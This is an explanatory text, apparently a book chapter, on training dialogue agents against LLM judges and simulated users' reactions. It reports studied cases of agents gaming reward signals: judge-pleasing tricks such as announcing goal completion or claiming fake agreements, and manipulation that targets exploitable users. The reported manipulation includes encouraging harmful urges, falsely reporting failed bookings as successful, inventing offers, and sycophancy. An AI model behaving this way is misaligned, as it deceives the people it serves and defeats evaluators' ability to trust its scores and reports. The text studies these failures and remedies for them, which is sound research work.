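To build SOTOPIA, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 write 90 scenarios and 40 characters, then corrected the results by hand. Each character has an occupation, a personality, a set of values and a secret. The researchers matched every scenario with five suitable pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks, and gave each character in a pair a private goal. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything in each other's profiles except the secret, while strangers see nothing.

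An episode lasts up to 20 turns. On each turn, a character can speak, make a gesture, do something physical such as playing music, stay silent or leave. GPT-4 then reads the episode and scores each character on seven dimensions. The last column of the table shows how closely GPT-4's scores matched those of human raters when models played the characters.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses | Correlation with human scores |
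|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its goal | 0.71 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost | 0.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or got worse | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character | 0.45 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned anything new and important | 0.33 |
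| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke moral rules or laws | 0.33 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it revealed what it wanted to hide | 0.22 |

For each dimension, the judge has to explain its reasoning and give a whole-number score. A 10 for goal completion means complete success, but the instructions don't say how to score partial success. If the seller wanted $90 for the chair and got $85, the judge has to decide whether that deserves a 5 or a 9. This flexibility lets the same question apply to selling a chair and comforting a friend, but it also makes the score depend heavily on how the judge tends to score partial success.

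### Agreement with human raters

Zhou and colleagues had people score 200 episodes using the same instructions as GPT-4. Only 43 of 235 applicants passed the qualifying test, and two of them rated each episode. Even these raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.503. With the scores grouped into five bands, this means that two raters chose the same band about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random choices.

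GPT-4's scores for goal completion correlated with the average human score at 0.71 when models played the characters and 0.78 when people did. Most of the other correlations were lower when people played the characters. When GPT-4 disagreed with the raters, it more often gave the higher score, especially for secrets and social rules. A judge that is lenient about broken rules would be a weak safeguard against the invented offer.

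The correlation of 0.22 for secrets is hard to interpret because models rarely revealed any. The four models in the study had average secret scores between −0.07 and −0.14, so nearly every episode must have scored zero, and a few scoring mistakes could make the correlation low. Those mistakes still matter in training, because the rare episodes in which a policy reveals a secret are the only ones from which it can learn not to.

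Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could replace human raters on some dimensions, "with some caution", and suggested using its scores as a training reward. Cost is a good reason to try this, since the raters took 10 to 15 minutes per episode and earned $12.40 an hour, or about $2.60 per rating. At that rate, rating each of the 160,000 conversations in the earlier training example once would cost more than $400,000, on top of the $400,000 for holding them.

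### SOTOPIA-π: training on the judge's score

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) put this suggestion into practice. GPT-4 wrote 100 new scenarios for each round of training, which the researchers did not check by hand. Training then had two stages:

- **Imitation.** Two GPT-4 agents held ten conversations in each scenario, and GPT-4 scored how well each side reached its goal. The researchers kept each side's two best conversations, plus any others in which both sides scored above a threshold. They trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate them.
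- **Self-training.** The new model talked to itself, GPT-4 scored the conversations, and the researchers trained the model further on the top 20 per cent in each scenario.

Training only on the conversations that pass the filter is simpler than PPO or GRPO. It amounts to giving those conversations a reward of 1 and the rest a reward of 0.

Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the models on SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenarios, with GPT-3.5 as the partner. GPT-4 and human raters scored the same 28 conversations for each model. The table shows the average scores for goal completion.

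| Model | Judge's score | People's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Self-training only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Imitation only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Imitation, then self-training | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The judge scored the fully trained model only 0.18 points below GPT-4, while people scored it 0.96 points below. The judge's scores were higher than people's by 1.42 points for the trained model and 0.64 for GPT-4. Training raised the judge's score by 2.46 points and people's by 1.40, a little over half as much.

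These figures are uncertain because they come from only 28 conversations per model. The 0.96-point difference between the trained model and GPT-4 could be due to chance (p = 0.21), and the improvement that people saw narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The near-tie in the judge's scores also seems to be partly luck, since the trained model was 0.58 points behind when GPT-4 scored a larger set of 140 conversations from the same scenarios. The human scores are probably more consistent than people's opinions would normally be, because the researchers discarded and replaced about a fifth of the ratings after raters strongly disagreed.

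The judge also became worse at telling the trained model's good conversations from its bad ones. Its correlation with human scores was 0.76 for the original Mistral-7B and 0.58 for the fully trained model. After self-training alone, the correlation rose to 0.86.

The partners' results suggest that the judge may have overvalued friendly agreement. Human raters scored GPT-3.5 higher on reaching its own goals when it talked to the trained model (5.55) than when it talked to GPT-4 (3.64). The trained model did worse than its partner, while GPT-4 did better than its partner. Wang, Yu and colleagues think the trained model reached agreement more often. It may also have conceded too much, and a judge could overlook how little one side got out of a friendly agreement.

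### Why selecting on a noisy score inflates it

Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of a conversation plus an error:

S = Q + E

If the judge's errors are independent of the conversations' true quality and both follow a bell curve, error accounts for an average share of 1 − r² of a high score's distance above the mean, where r is the correlation between score and quality. With r = 0.71, this share is about half. The two highest-scoring conversations out of ten score, on average, 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation of the judge's scores is 2 points, these two score about 2.5 points above average, but their quality is only about 1.3 points above average. The judge overrates them, even though its errors average zero over all ten, because a conversation is more likely to be selected if an error raised its score.

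This explains why the selected conversations have inflated scores, but not why the trained model's new conversations do. If the judge's errors were random, the errors on new conversations would average zero. The inflation lasts only if some of the errors depend on features that the model can learn to produce.

Suppose the judge adds a point whenever the seller ends by saying that both sides got what they wanted. Conversations with this line are more likely to pass the filter, so the model learns to use it. If the same judge then tests the model, it adds the point again, while human raters base their scores on the price.

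GRPO can make the problem worse. Suppose two attempts both end in a sale at $85, and the judge gives 8 to the one with the cheerful line and 7 to the other. The mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Because the sales are equally good, the entire training signal comes from the judge's preference for the cheerful line. This is likely to happen more often as the policy improves and its attempts become similar in quality.

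The same thing can happen outside conversation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that an automatic optimiser found, without being told, that certain keywords affected a judge's score. Using them raised the score more easily than doing more precise work.

Selection may not be the only cause of the gap between the judge's scores and people's in SOTOPIA-π. Most of the increase came with imitation, which widened the gap from 0.36 to 1.27. The model was copying GPT-4's conversations and GPT-4 was also the judge, so the model may have learned a style that GPT-4 favours without learning GPT-4's bargaining skill.

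### Training a model to sound human

A judge can be easy to exploit even when it has a correct answer to compare with. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the next line in everyday conversations written by people. In one version, another copy of the model compared each predicted line with the real one and gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including the same information.

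The judge's scores rose throughout training to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 when the model could write out its thoughts before replying. But the replies became long, repetitive and excessively polite. Some repeated earlier lines word for word, and others offered several possible replies in brackets. When the researchers blocked the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, the model learned new ones.

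Other versions learned from the probability that the model gave to the person's real line. The simplest was ordinary imitation. In a more elaborate version, the model wrote out its thoughts first, and training reinforced thoughts that made the real line more probable. Rambling doesn't help here, because giving more probability to a rambling reply leaves less for the real line.

Two people compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which were which. The table shows how often they preferred the model's reply, along with the average log-probability of the real lines, where a number closer to zero is better.

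| Training | Log-probability of real lines | Preferred to the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with thoughts | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability of the real line, with thoughts | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The human comparison is more convincing than the log-probability results, because the last two methods directly train the model to raise the log-probability. In the human comparison, training on this judge's score clearly made the replies worse. The difference between imitation and the version with thoughts is too small to be reliable with 100 replies.

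The judge in this experiment was weak. Gandhi and colleagues chose it because it was cheap and its scores correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, which correlated above 0.5 with human scores on the two criteria. They also penalized drift from the original model only slightly. A better judge and a stronger penalty might have delayed the failure.

Training on the likelihood of real replies also can't replace a reward in most conversations with a goal, because, like behaviour cloning, it copies people's poor bargains along with their good ones. It is better suited to training a simulated buyer, which is supposed to behave like an ordinary person.

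### Separate judges for training and testing

If a policy learns the quirks of one judge, testing it with a different judge should reveal some of the inflation in its score. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this approach with AMPO, a variant of GRPO that teaches a model when to reason at length and when to reply quickly. Qwen2.5-72B scored the replies in training, and GPT-4o scored the conversations in testing.

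The training judge rated progress towards the goal from 0 to 10 before and after each reply. The reward depended on the share of the remaining points that the reply gained. If the seller's progress rose from 4 to 7, the reply gained three of the remaining six points and earned 0.75. A reply that left the rating unchanged earned 0.5, and one that lowered it earned less.

In early experiments, Wang, Li and colleagues noticed that the model wrote longer answers without using better strategies, so they multiplied the reward by a factor that depended on length. An answer of 175 tokens or fewer kept its full reward, one of 250 tokens kept half, and one of 325 or more earned nothing. Without this factor, the average output, including the reasoning, grew from 647 to 1,617 tokens per turn, and the goal score on the hard scenarios fell from 7.85 to about 7.5.

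AMPO raised the goal score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these scenarios from 6.21 to 7.85, as scored by GPT-4o. A different judge supplied the reward during training, so the model could not have raised this score by exploiting quirks unique to that judge. But a bias that both judges share, such as overvaluing polite agreement, could still inflate the score.

Zhou and colleagues had also validated a 2023 version of GPT-4, not GPT-4o, using models that had not been trained to raise a judge's score. SOTOPIA-π suggests that a judge's agreement with human raters may not last once models are trained on that judge's scores.

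### Comparing several judges

Wang, Li and colleagues also had two other models score the results. The table shows goal scores on the hard scenarios for the Qwen model trained with GRPO and with AMPO.

| Judge | GRPO | AMPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.00 | 7.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.44 | 8.58 |

All three judges preferred AMPO, but their scores for it differed by up to 1.27 points, three times the largest difference between the two methods. A score of 7.85 therefore means little unless the reader knows which judge gave it. Wang, Li and colleagues note that nobody had validated the two alternative judges against people in SOTOPIA, so they treat these results only as supplementary evidence. Both methods used the same judge in training, and the comparison leaves out the original model, so it can't show how much of their improvement over that model was real.

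A developer can also average several judges' scores during training. This helps to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. With three judges whose errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of the average error is about 1.2. If their errors correlate at 0.5, it is about 1.6, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 1.4.

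Judges seem to share weaknesses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied models trained against judges that had no reference answers. The models' answers became more convincing but not more correct, and when one judge missed an error, judges from other model families also missed it. The paper reports that changing the judging procedure can prevent these errors, but it studied questions with correct answers, and a negotiation usually has no correct answer.

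### Evidence from outside the judge

The best evidence that AMPO's improvement was real comes from measures that did not use a judge model. Three people compared its conversations with those of models trained by GRPO, imitation and another method, without knowing which model produced each conversation. They preferred AMPO's for goal completion, relationships and material benefits. Any two of them agreed about 73 per cent of the time.

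The researchers also gave the raters a checklist of tricks that had appeared during their experiments. These included announcing "##100% GOAL completion##", claiming a consensus before any discussion, and ending with a summary of an agreement that never happened. The raters found none of them in AMPO's conversations, but a checklist of crude tricks can't rule out subtler ones, such as flattery that appealed to the raters as well as the judge.

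*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) also used a human comparison to evaluate an agent trained in SOTOPIA. But its three raters, all linguistics students, made their choices together, so the result doesn't show how often they would have agreed independently.

AMPO also did well in NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games scored by profit, although none of the models had trained on these games. In a buying and selling game, training with AMPO raised the Qwen model's average profit against GPT-4o from 11.9 to 17.9, and GPT-4o's own profit rose from about 2 to 6. Both sides probably earned more because they reached more deals. Training on a judge's score can therefore improve negotiation even when results are measured in profit.

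The gains can still depend on which model plays the partner. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested a model trained with Sotopia-RL, which also uses judge scores, on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios. It beat an imitation model by 1.75 points when the partner was Qwen2.5-7B but trailed it by 0.77 points when the partner was GPT-5.5.

### Yes-or-no criteria

Another remedy is to replace the scale from 0 to 10 with specific questions. For the chair, the list might include:

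- Did the parties agree on a price of at least $90?
- Did the seller mention an offer that did not exist?
- Did the buyer say they might come back?

The reward could be the share of questions that get the desired answer. Specific questions reduce the effect of a generally favourable impression on the score. They also make the judge easier to check, because a developer can see which questions it gets wrong. A program could answer the question about the price, so persuading the judge would not change that part of the score.

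A policy may still learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion but not its purpose. If the judge checks whether the seller asked about the buyer's needs, the seller can ask and then ignore the answer. A yes-or-no scale is also coarse. A seller who gets $89 for the chair and one who gives it away both fail the question about the price, so the policy learns nothing from the difference unless another question covers it.

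A reliable score requires a capable judge as well as clear criteria. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which uses lists of criteria to assess research papers, found that the quality of the judge mattered as much as the quality of the criteria. The criteria carried over from one strong judge to another, so a developer might not have to rewrite them for each new model.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* is more pessimistic about written instructions. The researchers revised a judge of code quality over six rounds, comparing its scores with expert labels for 54 projects. They tightened the definitions of the scores, capped the score for known defects and told the judge to verify its reasoning. They argue that a judge can ignore any of these instructions, but that a system can force it to write its reasons before the score. Writing reasons is unlikely to be enough by itself, because SOTOPIA's judge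 also has to explain its scores and still overrated the trained model in SOTOPIA-π.

### Do newer judges hold up better?

Many researchers still use an old model as the judge. *SAVOIR* (April 2026) evaluated its agents with GPT-4o, as earlier work on SOTOPIA did. Using the same judge keeps scores comparable between papers, but any weaknesses of GPT-4o still affect the results.

Newer judges can score conversations quite accurately when nobody has trained a policy to maximise their scores. *SocialGym* (2026) used Qwen3.8-27B to apply SOTOPIA's seven scores to 4,588 episodes of social games with known winners. In competitive games, the player with the better result also had the higher overall score in 92.5 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. The transcript showed who had won, which made the judge's task easier. Without the score for goal completion, agreement was still 81 per cent. Winners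 may have behaved better in other respects too, or the result may have influenced the judge's other scores.

We have less evidence about what happens when a policy trains on a newer judge's scores. Gandhi and colleagues report that the tricks their model had learned worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5 than on the small judge used in training. This result is encouraging but doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.5 is more robust, because tricks learned from one judge will usually work less well on another, even one with just as many weaknesses. To test its robustness, they would have had to train a policy on its scores, which they considered too expensive.

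Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a recent judge. The model played both characters in SOTOPIA, and GPT-5 scored each one at the end of the conversation. In conversations with the original model, the trained model scored higher on the dimensions used as the reward. It improved even more on skills not included in the reward, such as empathy and seeking compromise.

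These results don't show that people would see the same improvement, because a version of GPT-5 also scored the tests. If it tends to give the trained model's style higher scores, the scores for empathy and compromise could rise along with the rest. Jiang, Shi and colleagues applied their method to the game Werewolf as well as to SOTOPIA, and they also report reward hacking as one of its main difficulties. They propose filtering out low-quality turns, so even with a recent judge they did not rely on the final score alone.

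A more direct test would repeat the human comparison from SOTOPIA-π with two copies of the same model, one trained on an old judge's scores and the other on a new judge's. If people's scores rose almost as much as the new judge's did, the new judge would be a safer source of reward. The test would need far more than 28 conversations per model, but people would rate only conversations from the finished models, not every conversation in training. At about $2.60 per rating, having two people score 400 conversations from each copy would cost about $4,200.

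## Rewards from the simulated partner's reaction

A developer can ask the simulated person how well the conversation went, instead of having a judge infer it from the transcript. For example, the chair buyer's satisfaction rating can be the seller's reward. Such a *partner-reported reward* can also be a mood, a decision to buy or a vote.

The same language model could serve as partner or judge, but a judge that scores the finished transcript can't change the conversation. The simulated buyer has a private goal and reports how its character feels, and that feeling can also affect what it says next. For example, an irritated buyer may haggle harder or leave.

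### RLVER: a simulated mood as the reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used this kind of reward to train a model to support people emotionally. Their simulated user comes from SAGE, a test that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*. Training works as follows:

1. A language model writes a persona and a troubling event. It also receives one of eight hidden intentions, such as wanting someone to listen or wanting useful advice.
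2. The policy replies to the person's opening message.
3. DeepSeek-V3, which plays the person, analyses what the reply expresses, whether it suits the hidden intention and how the character would feel. It then changes an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by between −10 and +10.
4. DeepSeek-V3 writes the person's next message to match the new score. Below 40 the messages become negative, and at 100 the person says thank you and goodbye.
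5. The conversation ends when the score reaches 100, falls to about zero or hits the turn limit. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

If the score starts at 50 and four replies change it by +8, −5, +10 and +7, the final score is 70 and the reward is 0.70. A later benchmark, *EIBench* (2026), tracks the person's negative emotion and their relationship with the agent separately.

RLVER raised the average final score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 13.3 to 79.2 on 100 test scenarios. The share of conversations reaching 100 rose from 2 to 42 per cent, and the share ending below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models of mid-2025, scored 82.4. But the test used the same simulator and eight hidden intentions as the training, so part of the Qwen model's score may be due to training with this particular simulator. In casual chat, which it was not trained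 on, the Qwen model improved from 37.8 to 62.1, while Gemini scored 83.3.

During training, the policy used more praise and more of what Wang, Ma and colleagues call deep empathy, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. They interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. But in half of the 500 training scenarios, the simulated user's hidden goal is to get advice, analysis or help with self-reflection, so the simulated users may have rewarded warmth even when their goal was something else. The researchers say that their standard simulated user may respond well to general encouragement that doesn't address its goal.

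They also built a stricter simulated user that required its goal to be addressed and revealed less about itself. Training with it gave worse results, even when the stricter user also did the testing. On that test, the model trained with the standard user scored 59.6, and the model trained with the stricter user scored 44.7. A policy that rarely gets a good reaction probably has too little to learn from.

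### Is a mood score verifiable?

Researchers usually call a reward verifiable when a program can check the result against a right answer, as in τ-bench. Wang, Ma and colleagues call their emotion score verifiable and deterministic because each change results from written reasoning about the persona and the conversation. A developer can read that reasoning, and a program can add up the changes, but DeepSeek-V3 assigns each value, such as +8 or −3, and there is no right answer to check it against. "Traceable" would therefore describe RLVER's reward more accurately. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable" because it has no such answer. *Echo-N1* (2025) also treats companionship as non-verifiable and scores it with trained reward models.

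Zhang, Ma and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the scores could still be realistic. The first is that, across ten models, the final scores correlated at 0.82 with ratings on a questionnaire psychologists use to assess counselling relationships. However, DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire using thoughts it had written while playing the person, so the correlation mainly shows that DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with itself.

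The other evidence comes from four annotators, who read 100 partial conversations and said whether the person's mood should rise or fall. The simulator's answer matched an annotator's 85.3 per cent of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with each other 78.5 per cent. This supports the direction of the changes but not their size, which also affects the reward. The annotators were also guessing how someone else would feel.

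### Training on the approval of users who can be exploited

A policy can get a good reaction by helping the person or by manipulating them with flattery, false reassurance or lies. In the chair sale, the buyer who believed the invented rival offer gave a satisfaction rating of 8 that evening. The rating was high because the buyer didn't know the offer was invented. A judge who knew this could lower the seller's score.

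Agreeing with a simulated user doesn't always raise the user's emotion score. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) describes an RLVER-trained agent that endorsed a user's hostile view of a conflict, after which the score fell to 10. This is only one conversation, though, and the paper uses it to illustrate the advantages of its own method, which reached 98.

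Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when some users reward harmful behaviour. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Another copy of that model played most of the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current policy, then trained it towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated. The conversations lasted only one or two turns and took place in four settings:

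- **Therapy-like conversations.** Users wanted support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and the policy learned to encourage them.
- **Booking a ticket.** The booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. The policy learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice on a risky choice.** The policy learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead.
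- **Politics.** The policy learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, even extreme ones.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made a small minority of users exploitable. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2 per cent were exploitable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the notes didn't describe the exploitable users as gullible.

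A small minority of exploitable users is enough because the policy can treat users differently. Suppose 2 per cent of users are exploitable, and a harmful reply raises the reward by 0.8 with them and lowers it by 0.5 with anyone else. Giving the reply to everyone changes the average reward by 0.02 × 0.8 − 0.98 × 0.5, or about −0.47. Giving it only to exploitable users raises the average by 0.016, with no loss to offset the gain. The harm is also hard to notice in an average over all users. After training with 2 per cent exploitable users, the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

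These results show what training can do when exploitable users exist, but they don't measure how common such users are. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harm, and they acknowledge that the setting with risky choices is unrealistic. When they trained over as many as ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, but they expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

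### Simulated customers and voters in *Moloch's Bargain*

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used purchases, votes and likes instead of ratings. Their models wrote single messages rather than conversations. These were sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each chose between two messages. The researchers trained the writing models to imitate the message that most of the 20 preferred. In a version called text feedback, the writing models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The writing models had instructions to stay faithful to the source material.

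The table shows the results of training with text feedback. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's. GPT-4o checked the sales pitches for deceptive practices and the other messages for figures that were not in the source.

| Task and model | Win rate | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
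| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, but the paper's abstract makes the trade-off sound larger than it is. For example, it links a 6.3 per cent increase in sales to a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0 per cent is relative to a low starting rate and amounts to about three more deceptive pitches across 1,024 test products. The increase is much clearer for Qwen's social media posts, where the number with unsupported figures rose from about 17 to 49.

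El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Deceptive sales claims increased again, but campaign statements on average contained no more unsupported figures than before. The effect therefore depends partly on the simulated audience.

The researchers also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one written by the Llama model before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, very close to the simulated customers' 55.9 per cent. Only 38 people made these choices, so the result is less certain than 925 independent votes would be.

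Deception can't explain most of this improvement, because GPT-4o flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the trained model's pitches as deceptive. The model mainly learned to write more appealing pitches, and it also made things up slightly more often. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

### A wrong reaction or a wrong aim

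Partner-reported rewards can fail in two ways, which need different remedies. One is a *wrong reaction*, where the simulated person responds in a way a real person wouldn't. The car buyer in LMRL Gym who agreed to pay $5,000 over the limit after hearing the price five times is probably an example.

The other is a *wrong aim*, where the simulated person responds much as people do, but the developer shouldn't be trying to produce that response. A traveller who can't see that a booking failed will be pleased to hear it succeeded. In 66 of RLVER's 500 training scenarios, the person wants to hear that they did nothing wrong. Their mood improves when the policy agrees, which is realistic, but the reward doesn't depend on whether they were at fault. The sycophantic GPT-4o update suggests the same problem can arise with real users.

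A developer can find wrong reactions by comparing the simulator's responses with those of people in the same situation. To find a wrong aim, the developer has to compare people's first reactions with what they think once they know the facts. A lie that fools the simulated buyer may fool people too, and their first reactions would then match the simulator's. Making the simulator more realistic corrects wrong reactions but can make a wrong aim more harmful, because a policy that has learned to deceive a realistic buyer is more likely to deceive real ones.

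### Penalising false beliefs

One response to a wrong aim is to subtract a penalty when the policy misleads its partner. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure deception by its effect on the listener's beliefs. They call the measure *belief misalignment*:

M = (1/n) × (Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ after| − Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ before|)

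Here φᵢ is 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false, bᵢ is how strongly the listener believes it, and n is the number of utterances the speaker makes. A language model estimates the beliefs.

Suppose the chair buyer cares whether a rival offer exists, which it doesn't, and whether the chair is sturdy, which it is. The buyer's belief in the rival offer rises from 0.2 to 0.9, which adds 0.7 to the total error. The belief that the chair is sturdy rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which removes 0.4. If the seller spoke three times, M is (0.7 − 0.4) / 3 = 0.1. One weakness of the measure is that a seller can partly offset a lie by telling the buyer something true.

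Across 60 conversations, this measure correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of deception, a stronger correlation than four alternative measures had. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues then trained a model to be less deceptive when persuading a buyer to view a house. PPO reduced the misalignment score to 0.11 on a rescaled range of 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 for a standard instruction-tuned model. The task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Imitating a filtered set of conversations kept the task reward at 0.52 but reduced misalignment only to 0.25.

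These results make it hard to tell how much honesty lowers the score. A model trained only to raise the task reward, with a different algorithm, also scored 0.40, so the training itself may have caused the low score.

The penalty could discourage the invented rival offer, because the scenario specifies whether a rival exists. It would not apply to flattery that doesn't change any belief on the list. It also relies on a language model to estimate what the listener believes, and a wrong estimate can distort the reward just as a wrong reaction from the simulated partner can.

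### Filtering the conversations and delaying the rating

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent manipulation by changing the training data. In one approach, they added ordinary safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the data in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but raised the models' scores on safety tests, so a harmful model could look safer than it was.

In the other approach, GPT-4o-mini discarded conversations it classified as harmful before the policy could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best on every task. In the booking task, filtering stopped the policy from falsely claiming success, but the policy learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

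Filtering can help with both faults, because the filter can reject a harmful reply whether or not a real user would have liked it. But filtering works only when the harm is visible in the conversation. A policy can also learn to exploit the cases the filter misses, as it can with a judge.

*RLHS* (2025) still uses the simulated user's rating, but collects it only after the user has made a decision and learned how it turned out. In the chair sale, the buyer would rate the seller after learning that the rival offer was invented. This addresses a wrong aim by rewarding the buyer's informed opinion instead of the first impression. But the simulator then has to predict both the consequences and the buyer's response to them, which creates more opportunities for wrong reactions.

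### Limiting the number of vouchers

A customer-service agent can also please customers by giving away too much. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with InteractCS-RL, which trains agents to handle complaints about late, damaged or missing food deliveries. The simulated customer rates its satisfaction at the end, and another language model scores each of the agent's turns. The agent can offer vouchers, but the target is to do so less than 30 per cent of the time.

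The reward for each turn is:

reward = customer satisfaction + quality of the turn − λ × (1 if the agent issues a voucher, otherwise 0)

Enough extra satisfaction could outweigh a fixed penalty, so InteractCS-RL adjusts λ after each training step. The adjustment depends on the current gap between the voucher rate and 30 per cent, past gaps and how quickly the gap is changing. If the agent keeps issuing too many vouchers, the penalty for each one increases.

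The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the more difficult of two groups of simulated customers.

| Training | Satisfaction (1–5) | Voucher rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 | 77.5% |
| Imitation of company conversations | 2.00 | 41.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, no voucher penalty | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed penalty | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, adjustable penalty | 2.74 | 30.8% |

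The adjustable penalty produced the highest satisfaction, 0.14 points above training without a penalty. This lead is modest, since the model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 across three test runs. The agent satisfied these customers without giving away more vouchers. However, the 7-billion-parameter model slightly exceeded the limit with these customers and reached 34.6 per cent with the easier ones. A 14-billion-parameter model stayed below 30 per cent with both groups.

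The voucher limit addresses a problem with the agent's aim, which is to please the customer. Real customers presumably like vouchers too, so a more realistic simulator wouldn't solve this problem. The limit is easy to enforce because a program can count vouchers without asking the customer anything. But the agent can still please the customer in other ways, such as by falsely promising that a replacement meal is on its way.

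Gao and colleagues' method also controls an average across many conversations. That suits a voucher budget, where it doesn't matter much which customers receive the vouchers. It is less suitable for lies, because a developer of an honest agent would want to prevent every lie, not just keep the average below a limit.

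## Dividing one outcome among many turns

Most of the rewards described so far arrive once, when the conversation ends. If the chair sells for $88, that reward doesn't show which of the seller's remarks helped get the price. Working this out is the problem of *credit assignment*. The simplest version of GRPO avoids it by giving every remark in a conversation the same credit.

### Ten remarks and one price

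Suppose the seller makes ten remarks, and each independently raises or lowers the final price by $1 with equal probability. The price then has a standard deviation of √10, or about $3.16. The correlation between one remark's contribution c and the final price P is:

corr(c, P) = SD(c) / SD(P) = 1/√10 ≈ 0.32

The square of this correlation is 0.1, so the price accounts for a tenth of the variation in any one remark's effect. Whatever the dollar amounts, the correlation is 1/√n when n turns contribute independently and equally to the variance of the outcome.

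If the final price is the only reward, training makes every remark in a sale more likely when the price is above average and less likely when it is below. A remark that added $1 ends up in a below-average sale about a quarter of the time, and training then makes it less likely. In sales with 20 remarks, this happens about a third of the time.

Such errors cancel out only over many conversations. Suppose one remark adds $1 to the final price and another lowers it by $1. Reliably detecting the difference from final prices takes about 35 conversations with each remark if the seller speaks 10 times per conversation, and about 75 if the seller speaks 20 times. The number of conversations needed grows roughly in proportion to their length.

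Real remarks differ in how much they affect the outcome, and their effects depend on one another. If one of ten remarks, disclosing the lowest acceptable price, accounts for half the variance in the outcome and the other nine share the rest equally, that remark correlates with the outcome at 0.71 and each of the others at only 0.24. The outcome is then a fairly good guide to whether the speaker made that one big mistake and a worse guide to the quality of the other remarks.

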